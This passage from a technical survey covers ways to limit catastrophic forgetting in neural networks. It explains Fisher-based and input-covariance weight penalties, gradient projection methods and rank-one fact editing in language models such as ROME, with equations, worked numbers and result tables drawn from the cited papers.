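Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, raise that objection and measure importance on the finished network instead. Let f(x) be the network's list of outputs for input x, and ‖f(x)‖² the sum of their squares. The importance of weight i is

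Ωᵢ = average over x of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|.

The sum of squares is a shortcut that needs only one gradient per example. In the paper's test, forgetting was about the same with a separate gradient for every output (0.51%) as with the sum of squares (0.50%).

The formula doesn't use labels, so any inputs can serve as preservation data, including those the network receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight image datasets in turn and computed the importances only from pictures of one flower species. The network's accuracy fell by 2% on that species and 8% on the flower dataset as a whole. This narrower protection left more of the network free to learn, so its accuracy on the last dataset was 84%, compared with 69% when the importances came from all the old data.

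They also compared the three measures on four pairs of tasks, such as recognizing birds and then indoor scenes. One competing method, incremental moment matching, trains with a uniform penalty and then averages the old and new models. The table gives averages over the four pairs.

| Method | Accuracy lost on the old task (points) | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.6 | 55.4% |
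| Uniform penalty, then averaging | 2.6 | 52.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.7 | 53.6% |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4% |
| Memory aware synapses | 0.8 | 53.1% |

The uniform penalty prevented almost three quarters of the forgetting. The weighted penalties prevented more and left the network better at the new task, though the averaging step makes this an imperfect test of weighting. The three importance measures differed less from one another than from the uniform penalty.

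### What the three measures have in common

The three measures may perform similarly because they estimate nearly the same quantity. Benzing (2020) argues in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information's diagonal.

The argument about synaptic intelligence is that gradient noise inflates its measure of importance. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is g + σ, where g is the true slope and σ is noise that averages to zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the weight moves by −(g + σ). Its contribution to the fall in loss is g(g + σ), which averages g². But synaptic intelligence uses the same batch for the slope and the step, so it records (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of the noise. If the true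 slope is 0.1 and the noise is +1 or −1, the method records 1.01 on average instead of 0.01.

Zenke and colleagues noticed that noise inflates their estimates, and they compensated with a smaller c. Benzing removed this bias by recomputing the slope on a second, independent batch, and found that the bias was five to six times as large as what remained of the estimate.

The square root comes from Adam, the optimizer in these experiments. Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's squared batch gradients and divides each step by √v. Each step's recorded contribution is therefore roughly proportional to the squared batch gradient divided by √v, or (g + σ)²/√v, and summing over training gives about v/√v = √v. Since v is a common rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal, synaptic intelligence is close to the square root of that diagonal. Its correlation with √v was almost 1 on permuted digits,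 but weaker on later photograph tasks, where a strong penalty disturbed the training path.

Benzing then compared the accuracy of penalties built from each part of the signal.

| Importance measure | Permuted digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Its noise term alone | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Noise bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Memory aware synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
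| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The noise term alone did as well as the full method, though it should be useless if the original explanation were right. The version that follows the explanation most closely did worst.

Memory aware synapses also approximates the square root of the Fisher, but for a different reason. After successful training, one class has nearly all the probability, so the gradient of the squared output depends almost entirely on that class. This makes the importance roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. If these gradients are normally distributed with a mean near zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their root mean square, which is the square root of the Fisher. Benzing found that the correlation between the importance and the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9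 on digits and close to 1 on photographs.

Nobody has a clear theoretical reason for preferring the square root here. Taking the root keeps the importances in the same order but narrows their range, so 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The narrower range made little difference on these two benchmarks.

If the noise account is right, synaptic intelligence should also get worse with larger batches, because they have less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 70.0%, while a measure that Benzing designed to estimate √v directly stayed at 74.4%. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) accepts the unification, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses the link with Adam to replace the Fisher in EWC with the squared gradients that the optimizer has already accumulated. Both versions of EWC did significantly better than a uniform penalty.

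### How much the estimator matters

Van de Ven also tested an option for EWC between the exact and the empirical Fisher. It draws one label per example from the model's own predictions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. On the small photographs it reached 83.8%, between the other two. All three results are within 1.6 points of each other, with standard errors of about 0.7 points, so their order is uncertain.

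Exact values need not take long to compute. Computing them on all the training data added 345 seconds to a run of 627 seconds, while using 500 examples per task added only 41. Squaring whole-batch gradients instead saved no time compared with using 500 examples. Van de Ven suspects that this shortcut is still the most common version in the published literature, because the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it.

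### Why importances shrink when a model is confident

Importances can almost vanish once a network has learned its task well, which is a more serious problem than the choice of estimator. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace this to the last layer of a classifier, which produces a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model is confident and correct, all of these slopes are close to zero, and the empirical Fisher squares them, which makes them smaller still.

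The true Fisher shrinks too, but more slowly. In the earlier yes-or-no example, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the true Fisher by a factor of about 100 and the empirical Fisher by a factor of 10,000.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when importances were computed after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data and had no effect. The paper instead computes them early, at the tenth pass through the data, so they measure what matters to a partly trained network. A much larger λ might also have worked.

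Liu and Chang's remedy, logit reversal, flips the sign of every score while computing the importances. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake, so its gradient is large. The table shows the effect on a picture with a score of 5 for the correct class and scores of −1 and −8 for two wrong classes. Each entry is the factor that a measure gives to the last-layer weights that produce that score.

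| Measure | Correct class (5) | Wrong class (−1) | Wrong class (−8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | almost 0 |
| Memory aware synapses, on logits | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Logit reversal | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

Memory aware synapses protects the class with a score of −8 the most, though that score could rise by several points without noticeably changing the probabilities. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection. They say that logit reversal avoids it, but it doesn't in this example. The reversed slopes must sum to zero, so the wrong classes together have to balance the correct one, and here a single wrong class takes nearly the whole share. With dozens of wrong classes, each share is usually small. When Liu and Chang averaged over all training pictures of one class out of 100, the correct class stood out.

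Wiest proposes a correction that doesn't depend on classification. Let g be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights, and r its gradient with respect to the network's outputs. The empirical Fisher averages ggᵀ, whereas Wiest averages

ggᵀ / (‖r‖² + τ),

with τ set to 1% of the median ‖r‖². The division cancels the size of the error signal and keeps the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. Examples with an error signal far below τ still count for little.

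The correction also limits the influence of bad data. Wiest trained a small two-class network with 5% of the labels flipped. The mislabeled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance in the empirical Fisher, but only 5% after the correction.

In Wiest's most careful tests, logit reversal had a modest effect on accuracy. With λ chosen on separate validation data, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, by 2.0 points over EWC (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1). It made no clear difference on a sequence of language tasks. In another set of experiments, where the best configuration of each method is reported, logit reversal reached 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below plain EWC at 59.8%, so its advantage does not hold in every set of experiments.

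### When new classes arrive and nobody names the task

Most of the results so far come from an easy form of the test, in which the network chooses only among the classes of one task. Zenke and colleagues gave most of their tasks separate output layers, as did van de Ven, and Aljundi and colleagues told the network at test time which task each picture belonged to. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes it has seen, without being told the task. *Towards Robust Continual Learning with Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization* (2023) notes that penalties that, like EWC, treat the old posterior as a prior fail in this setting when all classes share one output layer.

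Liu and Chang's experiments show how completely these methods can fail. The experiments split 100 classes of photographs into equal tasks and measured accuracy on all 100 classes after training on the last task. The first row of the table gives the score a hypothetical network would get if it were perfect on the final task and had forgotten everything else.

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
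|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the last task only | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 17.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| EWC | 20.8% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Online EWC | 26.6% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Memory aware synapses | 45.3% | 24.4% | 11.5% |
| EWC with logit reversal | 54.8% | 35.0% | 17.2% |

EWC and synaptic intelligence score about as well as they would if they had retained nothing from earlier tasks. Part of EWC's weakness here may come from the software, since Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, whose whole-batch estimates can need a far larger λ than exact values do. But even the best method in the table loses most of its accuracy as the number of tasks grows.

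The penalty doesn't compare the scores of old classes with those of new ones, which the test requires. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and gives a picture of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". It then trains on trucks and planes. The new data contains no cats or dogs, so raising the truck and plane scores on every input doesn't increase the new loss. The cat picture may end up with 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 7 for "truck". The network then answers "truck" unless it is told that the picture belongs to the first task, in which case it still answers "cat".

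The old loss compared cats only with dogs, so even a perfect copy of it would not prevent this mistake. EWC gave no importance to the weights behind the truck score because the old task did not use them. Better importances can keep the old scores steady, which probably explains the gains from logit reversal, but they cannot determine how high the truck score should be on a picture of a cat. Replay can, because it puts old and new examples in the same loss.

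### The nearly rank-one Fisher of diffusion models

Image generators are a good test of combining the two approaches because they can produce their own examples for replay. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step. During training, the network learns to predict the noise that a program has added to real images.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied the Fisher information of such networks. When an image is almost pure noise, the best prediction is close to a rescaled copy of the input, whatever the image shows. If the network behaves roughly linearly there, an assumption they support with measurements but do not prove, the gradients for different images all lie along one line and differ only in size. Let μ be their average. The empirical Fisher is then approximately cμμᵀ, a matrix of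 rank one, and the penalty for one old task becomes

(λ/2) c (μᵀΔ)², with c = average of (μᵀg)² / ‖μ‖⁴.

This method stores one vector and one extra number per task, about as much as the diagonal approximation. It penalizes only movement along μ.

A diagonal matrix represents this structure badly. If μ has 1,000 equal entries, the diagonal holds only a thousandth of the matrix's entries, so it underestimates the penalty for moving all the weights together by a factor of 1,000. It also penalizes changes that cancel out along μ, which should carry no penalty. Wang and colleagues checked the matrix directly on a digit generator small enough for its full Fisher to fit in memory. At one high noise level, the second-largest eigenvalue was about 2% of the largest. The diagonal approximation's error was close to 100% at every noise level, about the same error as replacing the matrix with zeros would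 give.

In the main test, models learned to generate new classes of images in stages. In replay, a frozen copy of the previous model generated images of earlier classes, and the current model learned to match the copy's outputs on them. The scores are Fréchet Inception Distances, which compare the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

| Method | 10 classes, 5 tasks | 1,000 classes, 20 tasks |
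|---|---|---|
| Training on all classes at once | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Diagonal penalty alone | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-one penalty alone | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay alone | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-one penalty | 50.5 | 48.5 |

The better matrix helped little on its own, but combined with replay it gave the best results. Adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the images worse. On the 1,000 classes, adding the rank-one penalty to replay also cut forgetting from 46.2 to 15.2 points.

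The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the diagonal penalty, because Wang and colleagues report a single λ of 15,000 and the best λ can differ greatly between estimators. Wiest found a diagonal EWC penalty useful on a digit generator, where it reduced the average denoising error from 0.068 to 0.030 without replay, although that error measures how accurately the model predicts noise, not image quality.

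Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, explain why the penalty needs replay. They treat the penalty as a limit on ΔᵀFΔ, which confines the weights to a region around each old solution. If no good solution to the new task lies where these regions overlap, the network must either forget old tasks or fail to learn the new one. Replay steers training toward weights that suit both old and new tasks. However, errors in the generated images accumulate during replay and the weights drift, and the penalty limits this drift. In their experiments on image generation and robot control, the combination had better final performance and less forgetting than either method alone.

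## Weighting by a layer's inputs (2015 to 2021)

The structure of a single layer allows an approximation that is more detailed than the diagonal one but smaller than the full matrix. A weight connects one input of the layer to one output, so its importance depends on how active the input is and how strongly the model's predictions depend on the output. Two fairly small matrices can hold this information for a whole layer. One describes only the layer's inputs, and several methods use it alone.

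### Two small matrices for each layer

A linear layer with input a and weight matrix W has output s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to s. A small increase in the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i by aⱼ times that increase, so the slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight is gᵢaⱼ. These slopes form the matrix gaᵀ. If a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), the weight from the second input to the first output has slope 3 × 2 = 6.

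The layer's Fisher information averages the products of all pairs of slopes. For the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ the product is gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ, which we can regroup as (aⱼaₗ)(gᵢgₖ). In matrix form,

F = average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ).

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the matrix on the left with that entry times the whole matrix on the right. F is still exact here, and still far too large. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, replaced the average of the products with the product of the averages:

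F ≈ A ⊗ G, with A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.

In this approximation, called K-FAC, A is the second moment of the layer's inputs, and G is the second moment of the gradients with respect to its outputs, computed with labels sampled from the model. Martens and Grosse wanted to speed up ordinary training, and their method requires the inverse of F. Because the inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, they only need to invert two small matrices.

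A weight matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, a typical size in a language model with 8 billion weights, has 58.7 million weights. Its Fisher information has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have about 222 million (14,336² + 4,096²). That is roughly four times as many as the diagonal approximation needs, but A and G cover interactions between all the weights in the layer.

The replacement is exact only if the products of inputs are uncorrelated with the products of gradients. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and gradient g, and there are two equally common examples, one with a = g = 1 and one with a = g = 0. The true Fisher value is ½, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼. If instead one example has a = 1 and g = 0 and the other has a = 0 and g = 1, the true value is 0, but K-FAC still gives ¼. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to be exact under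 any realistic assumptions. It still reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix on a small digit-recognition network.

### Dropping the output factor

For a change Δ to the weight matrix, the K-FAC penalty is ½ tr(ΔᵀGΔA), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Setting G to the identity leaves ½ tr(ΔAΔᵀ), which has a simple meaning. The change alters the layer's output on input a by Δa, and the squared length of that vector is

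‖Δa‖² = aᵀΔᵀΔa = tr(Δaaᵀ Δᵀ).

Averaging over the preservation data turns aaᵀ into A, so

E‖Δa‖² = tr(ΔAΔᵀ).

The penalty is therefore half the average squared change in the layer's output. If A is also the identity, the penalty becomes the uniform one.

Because the layer is linear, this penalty is exact for changes of any size, as long as the earlier layers keep supplying the same inputs, whereas the Fisher penalty is a local approximation. It also doesn't require the old model to be at a minimum. Computing A only requires running the preservation data through the network, without labels or gradients.

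The input-only penalty omits information about which output changes matter later in the network. Suppose a layer has two outputs and later layers don't use the second. Then G = diag(1, 0), and K-FAC lets the second output change freely during training. The input-only penalty is the same for equal changes to either output.

Ikram and colleagues prove a related result for the strict version of each method, which forbids every change with a nonzero penalty. If a change to one layer does not alter that layer's outputs on the preservation data, its penalty under the Gauss–Newton matrix is also zero. The reverse is not true, so an input-only constraint forbids some harmless changes, which leaves less room for new behavior. Their editing method, CrispEdit, keeps the output factor for this reason, while another editing method, AlphaEdit, uses only the inputs.

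In one important case the output factor makes no difference. Suppose the new demand fixes the layer's whole output change for some input k, so that Δk = r. Minimizing the K-FAC penalty with a vector of Lagrange multipliers ν gives GΔA = νkᵀ, or Δ = G⁻¹νkᵀA⁻¹. The demand then requires G⁻¹ν = r/(kᵀA⁻¹k), and hence

Δ = r kᵀA⁻¹ / (kᵀA⁻¹k).

G has canceled out because the demand already determines every output. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Moir* for any number of such demands at once. Fact editors such as ROME set this kind of demand. Ordinary training doesn't fix any layer's output in advance, so G does matter there.

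### K-FAC as a penalty against forgetting

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) puts both factors into the continual learning penalty. It keeps EWC's Bayesian derivation but replaces the diagonal Fisher with one K-FAC block per layer, so the penalty still omits interactions between layers.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each on 50 permuted-digit tasks in turn. With K-FAC, its final average accuracy was over 90%, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the tasks together. The diagonal versions did clearly worse. At every penalty strength λ that Ritter and colleagues plot, K-FAC gave higher accuracy on the first task, on the latest task and on average. The natural value of λ in the Bayesian derivation is 1, and the best value for K-FAC was 3. At that value the network did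 about equally well on the first and latest tasks, a balance that no value of λ achieved with the diagonal matrix.

A second experiment used five image datasets, with a separate output layer for each. The table gives the final accuracy on each dataset, in the order the network learned them.

| Penalty | Digits | Letters | Clothing | House numbers | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
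| Synaptic intelligence | 87.3% | 79.1% | 84.6% | 77.4% | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Diagonal, separate penalties (EWC) | 97.8% | 94.7% | 89.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 83.0% |
| Diagonal, single penalty | 96.5% | 93.4% | 88.1% | 81.8% | 53.8% | 82.7% |
| K-FAC, separate penalties | 97.9% | 94.9% | 89.3% | 85.8% | 58.8% | 85.3% |
| K-FAC, single penalty | 97.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 59.1% | 85.4% |

K-FAC raised the average by two to three points, with most of the gain on the last two datasets. The network learned the photographs last and had no chance to forget them, so the improvement on them came entirely from better learning. A diagonal matrix apparently blocks some harmless combinations of weight changes. The choice between one penalty and several, which Huszár and Kirkpatrick et al. had argued over, changed the average by at most 0.3 points.

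Ritter and colleagues also tried recomputing every old task's curvature at the current weights, which requires the old data. Recomputing made no significant difference on the permuted digits, so outdated importances did little harm in that test. They did not include a uniform penalty, so these results only compare weighted penalties with one another.

### Projecting updates away from old inputs

The hard version of an input-only penalty allows no change in a layer's output on old inputs, so the weight change Δ must satisfy Δa = 0 for every old input a. If the old inputs don't span the layer's whole input space, the weights can still change along the remaining directions. Three methods from 2018 to 2021 apply this constraint by altering each training step, and they differ mainly in how they choose the directions to protect.

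Orthogonal weights modification (OWM) comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*. Let X be a matrix whose columns are a layer's old inputs. OWM multiplies each update to the layer by

P = I − X(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀ = α(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹,

where α is a small constant. Since XXᵀ is the input second moment times the number of inputs, P is proportional to the inverse of the importance matrix with a little of the identity added. Along a direction in which XXᵀ has the value σ, an update shrinks to α/(σ + α) of its size. With α = 1, that is 1% for σ = 99 and 100% for a direction that the old inputs never use. OWM chooses no cutoff. It blocks directions by degrees, and becomes a true projection only as α goes to zero.

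The procedure does not require storing X:

1. Train on the first task without restrictions.
2. Run the task's data through the network again and, for each batch, take the mean x of the inputs to every layer.
3. Update P ← P − Pxxᵀ P / (1 + xᵀPx), which adds x to the protected inputs without inverting a matrix.
4. Train on the next task, multiplying every weight update by P, and then repeat from step 2.

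Using batch means saves time but weakens the protection of directions in which the examples in a batch differ. If two inputs are +1 and −1 along some direction, their mean is 0 and the direction looks unused. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a flaw in the derivation of OWM and significant gains in accuracy from a corrected method.

Zeng and colleagues tested OWM on learning new classes one at a time with a shared output layer. They used a pretrained network to extract features from each picture and OWM to train a classifier on those features. After learning 1,000 classes of photographs, the classifier reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for training on all the classes at once and 4.3% for plain sequential training. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, it reached 93.5%, compared with 97.5% and 35.9%. In both tests, the feature network had already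 been trained on the same classes. When it had been trained on only 500 of the characters, the classifier still reached nearly 80% accuracy on the other 3,255.

EWC fails at this kind of task, and much of the difference is probably due to the output factor, which input-only methods leave out. An input-only method protects all outputs equally, including those for classes the network has not yet learned, such as the "truck" score that EWC left unprotected in the earlier example. Zeng and colleagues initialize the output weights to zero, so the truck score on an old picture of a cat starts at zero and stays close to it.

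Gradient projection memory (GPM) makes an explicit choice of directions. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, run a sample of a task's examples through the trained network and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs' total squared length each one holds. GPM stores the top directions, just enough of them to reach a set share, such as 95% or 99%. If the columns of M are the stored directions, each new gradient D becomes

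D − DMMᵀ,

which removes the part that would act on them. After the next task, GPM first subtracts from the new inputs whatever M already covers. It then adds directions from the remainder until M covers the same share of the new task's inputs.

Saha and colleagues compared GPM with OWM, EWC and replay. The replay memory was about as large as GPM's maximum memory. Each cell gives the final average accuracy, followed by the percentage points of accuracy lost on earlier tasks.

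| Method | Permuted digits, 10 tasks | Small photographs, 10 tasks | Larger photographs, 20 tasks | Five unlike datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.9%, lost 3 | 72.5%, lost 0 | 60.4%, lost 0 | 91.2%, lost 1 |
| OWM | 90.7%, lost 1 | 50.9%, lost 30 | not tested | not tested |
| EWC | 90.0%, lost 4 | 68.8%, lost 2 | 52.0%, lost 12 | 88.6%, lost 4 |
| Replay | 87.2%, lost 11 | 71.7%, lost 6 | 58.9%, lost 7 | 88.3%, lost 4 |
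| All tasks at once | 96.7% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

GPM did better than EWC on all four tests and almost eliminated forgetting. OWM lost 30 points on the small photographs, where it had to train a whole convolutional network instead of a classifier on fixed features. In every test but the permuted digits, the network had a separate output layer for each task and was told which task each input came from. When the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks, GPM did worse than a replay-based method, and Saha and colleagues believe some replay is inevitable in that setting.

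*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adam-NSCL, which stores the input second moment itself. After each task, it averages the new matrix into the old one, weighted by the number of examples, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. K-FAC penalties can't be merged exactly in this way, because the sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. Adam-NSCL then looks for directions in which the second moment is close to zero. Exact zeros are rare, so it accepts every direction whose singular value is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. With a multiple of 50, the accepted directions accounted for less than 5% of the total second moment in every layer of a standard image classifier.

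The "Adam" in Adam-NSCL is the optimizer, which scales each weight's step separately. This scaling can make a projected step change the output on a protected input. Suppose the protected input is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which leaves the output on that input unchanged. If Adam divides the entries by 1 and 2, the step becomes (1, −0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. Adam-NSCL therefore lets Adam propose a step first and then projects it. GPM avoided the problem by using plain gradient descent.

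*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reprints the results for Adam-NSCL and EWC. On 100 classes of small photographs split into ten tasks, Adam-NSCL reached 75.0% accuracy and EWC 70.8%. On 25 tasks from a larger set, they reached 59.1% and 52.3%. Both methods forgot about the same amount, around 3 points on the small photographs and 7 on the larger set, so Adam-NSCL scored higher because it learned new tasks better, although its purpose is to prevent forgetting. Its null space is only approximate, and small effects on old outputs can add up over many steps.

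### Why room for new learning runs out

Each new task uses some input directions that earlier tasks did not, so the set of protected directions keeps growing. Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P, the number of independent input directions along which the weights can still change. With α at zero, each task lowers the rank by the number of new directions in its inputs. Once the old inputs span all n directions, P is zero and the layer can't change. If a layer has 100 inputs and each task adds 20 new directions, the layer can't change for the sixth task, however many weights it has.

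Similar tasks share directions and fill the space more slowly. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, 20 tasks drawn from one collection of photographs took up 76% of the available directions, while just five dissimilar datasets took up 78% in a network of the same type. They warn that no new learning will be possible once the memory is full. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing such methods, also lists limited room for new learning as a weakness of both GPM and Adam-NSCL.

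The methods can fail in different ways when old tasks leave few directions free. GPM protects a fixed share of each task's inputs, so the network stops learning once the memory is full. Adam-NSCL frees every direction whose importance is within a chosen multiple of the lowest, so a multiple of 1 or more always leaves at least one direction free. If the old tasks use every direction, changes along the free ones cause forgetting. OWM weakens updates instead of blocking them, and a larger α allows more learning but causes more forgetting. Zeng and colleagues also suggest letting the influence of old inputs fade, as online EWC does with old importances, or adding layers.

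Protecting more directions also brings diminishing returns. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model with 256 million weights on eight kinds of text in turn. When Adam-NSCL protected 16 directions at each point instead of 2, the forgetting score fell only from 11.4 to 10.4, with little gain beyond 12 directions. Another projection method, OGP, scored 9.6 with 2 directions.

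Input-only protection also prevents a layer from learning a new response to an old input, however few the tasks, because it holds every output on that input fixed. Zeng and colleagues faced this problem when training one classifier to recognize 40 attributes of faces, such as smiling, from the same pictures. They added a layer of fixed random weights before the classifier and multiplied each unit's activity by a random number specific to the task, so the same face produced a different input for each attribute. The classifier learned all 40 in turn, with accuracy very close to that of 40 separate classifiers trained together.

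### Turning the penalty into a signal on activity

The projection methods use activations to decide how the weights may change. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, instead convert a weight penalty into a signal that acts on the activations during training. Their method is called Equilibrium Fisher Control. Let φ be the activities entering a neuron, θ its incoming weights, θ_A their values after the old task and F the diagonal Fisher for those weights. The neuron receives the signal

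γ = β φᵀF(θ − θ_A),

where β sets its strength. This is the slope of the EWC penalty, weighted by the current input. An ordinary penalty pulls on the weights in the same way whatever example the network is processing. This signal is strong only when the example uses important weights that have moved.

During training, a second signal ψ pushes the neurons toward the correct answer for the new task. Together the two signals multiply each neuron's normal activity by exp(ψ + γ). The network runs until its activities settle, with ψ as small as possible, and the weights then change so that a smaller ψ is enough next time. According to de Haan and colleagues' analysis, the resulting update is approximately the new gradient multiplied by the inverse of the full old Fisher matrix, even though the method stores only the diagonal. When they checked this on a network small enough to compute the full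 matrix, the old loss rose about as much as with a penalty based on that matrix.

The largest gains came when the network had to choose among all classes without knowing the task. On digits split into five tasks, the method reached 51.4% accuracy, against 19.8% for EWC and 71.1% for replay with 200 stored examples. On 200 classes of photographs, the method reached 8.8%, EWC 4.6% and replay 10.5%. When the network knew the task, the method was only one to three points better than EWC. In the small test, the loss over all classes rose again even with a penalty that used the full Fisher matrix.

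The method takes a lot of computation because the network's activity has to settle before every weight update. De Haan and colleagues say it does not scale well to larger networks, and that its stored diagonal still goes out of date as the weights change.

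## Key covariance in fact editing (from 2020)

An input-only penalty keeps a layer's output steady on old inputs. Fact editing also requires the output to change by a set amount on a particular input. A formula then gives the weight change directly, so a single edit can take seconds. Most of these formulas weight the change by the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, which researchers in this field call the key covariance, although they don't subtract the mean.

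### Rewriting one rule in an image generator

The method began with image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to change one rule in a network, such as how it draws the tops of towers, without changing the others.

"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" (2020) treats one layer as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The layer's input is a key k, its output is a value v, and its weight matrix W stores many pairs for which Wk ≈ v. If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, adding rkᵀ to W changes the output for k by r without changing the outputs for the other keys. But a layer with N inputs can have at most N perpendicular keys. With more than N, some keys overlap, and the best W is the one that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns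 of K and V are the keys and values.

Suppose W is at that minimum. The slope of the error is then zero, and a change Δ raises the error by exactly tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = KKᵀ. The editor minimizes this rise while requiring Δk = r, where r is the desired output minus the current one. The solution is the one derived earlier for a single layer:

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the result, so an average over a sample of keys works as well as the full sum. Each row of Δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the new value affects only the size of each row. Because the layers Bau and colleagues edited also contained nonlinear steps, for which the formula isn't exact, they kept the direction C⁻¹k and found the row sizes by gradient descent.

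With the earlier numbers, C = diag(100, 1) and k = (1, 1), the formula gives Δ = r(0.0099, 0.990). This changes the output for an old key of (10, 0) by about 0.1r. That key is of typical size, since the first input has an average square of 100. Replacing C with the identity gives Δ = r(0.5, 0.5), which changes the same output by 5r, five times the intended edit. The weighted change does disturb an old key of (0, 1) more, by 0.99r instead of 0.5r. But averaged over the old keys, the squared disturbance is about 25 times smaller with the weighting, as found earlier.

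Bau and colleagues tested the method by turning domes into spires in a generator of church pictures, using up to ten such directions. Over 10,000 images, 92% of the dome pixels changed as intended, and the rest of the picture changed by 0.02 on a standard measure of visible difference. Training the same layer without fixing the directions gave 81% and 0.29, and fine-tuning all the weights gave 41% and 0.36. The restricted method was less effective on another edit, where it raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for unrestricted training of the layer, though it again changed the rest of the image much less.

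These comparisons show that confining an edit to a few directions helps. They don't isolate the effect of C, because an edit along k itself would be confined to just as few directions. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later applied the same approach to image classifiers.

### Locating a fact in a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Transformers, the usual kind of language model, alternate between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME edits the second matrix, so the key is the output of the nonlinear function and the value is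 the block's output.

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts for 1,000 facts it completed correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and repeated the noisy run while restoring some internal activations to their original values. Restoring the output of ten consecutive feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for attention blocks at that token. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, and they chose layer 18 for editing.

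*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether causal tracing identifies the right layer to edit. The formula works for any layer, so the answer affects where to apply C but does not change the weighting itself.

An edit then takes four steps:

1. Compute the key. Run several short texts that end with the subject's name through the model, and average the input to the edited matrix at the last token of the name.
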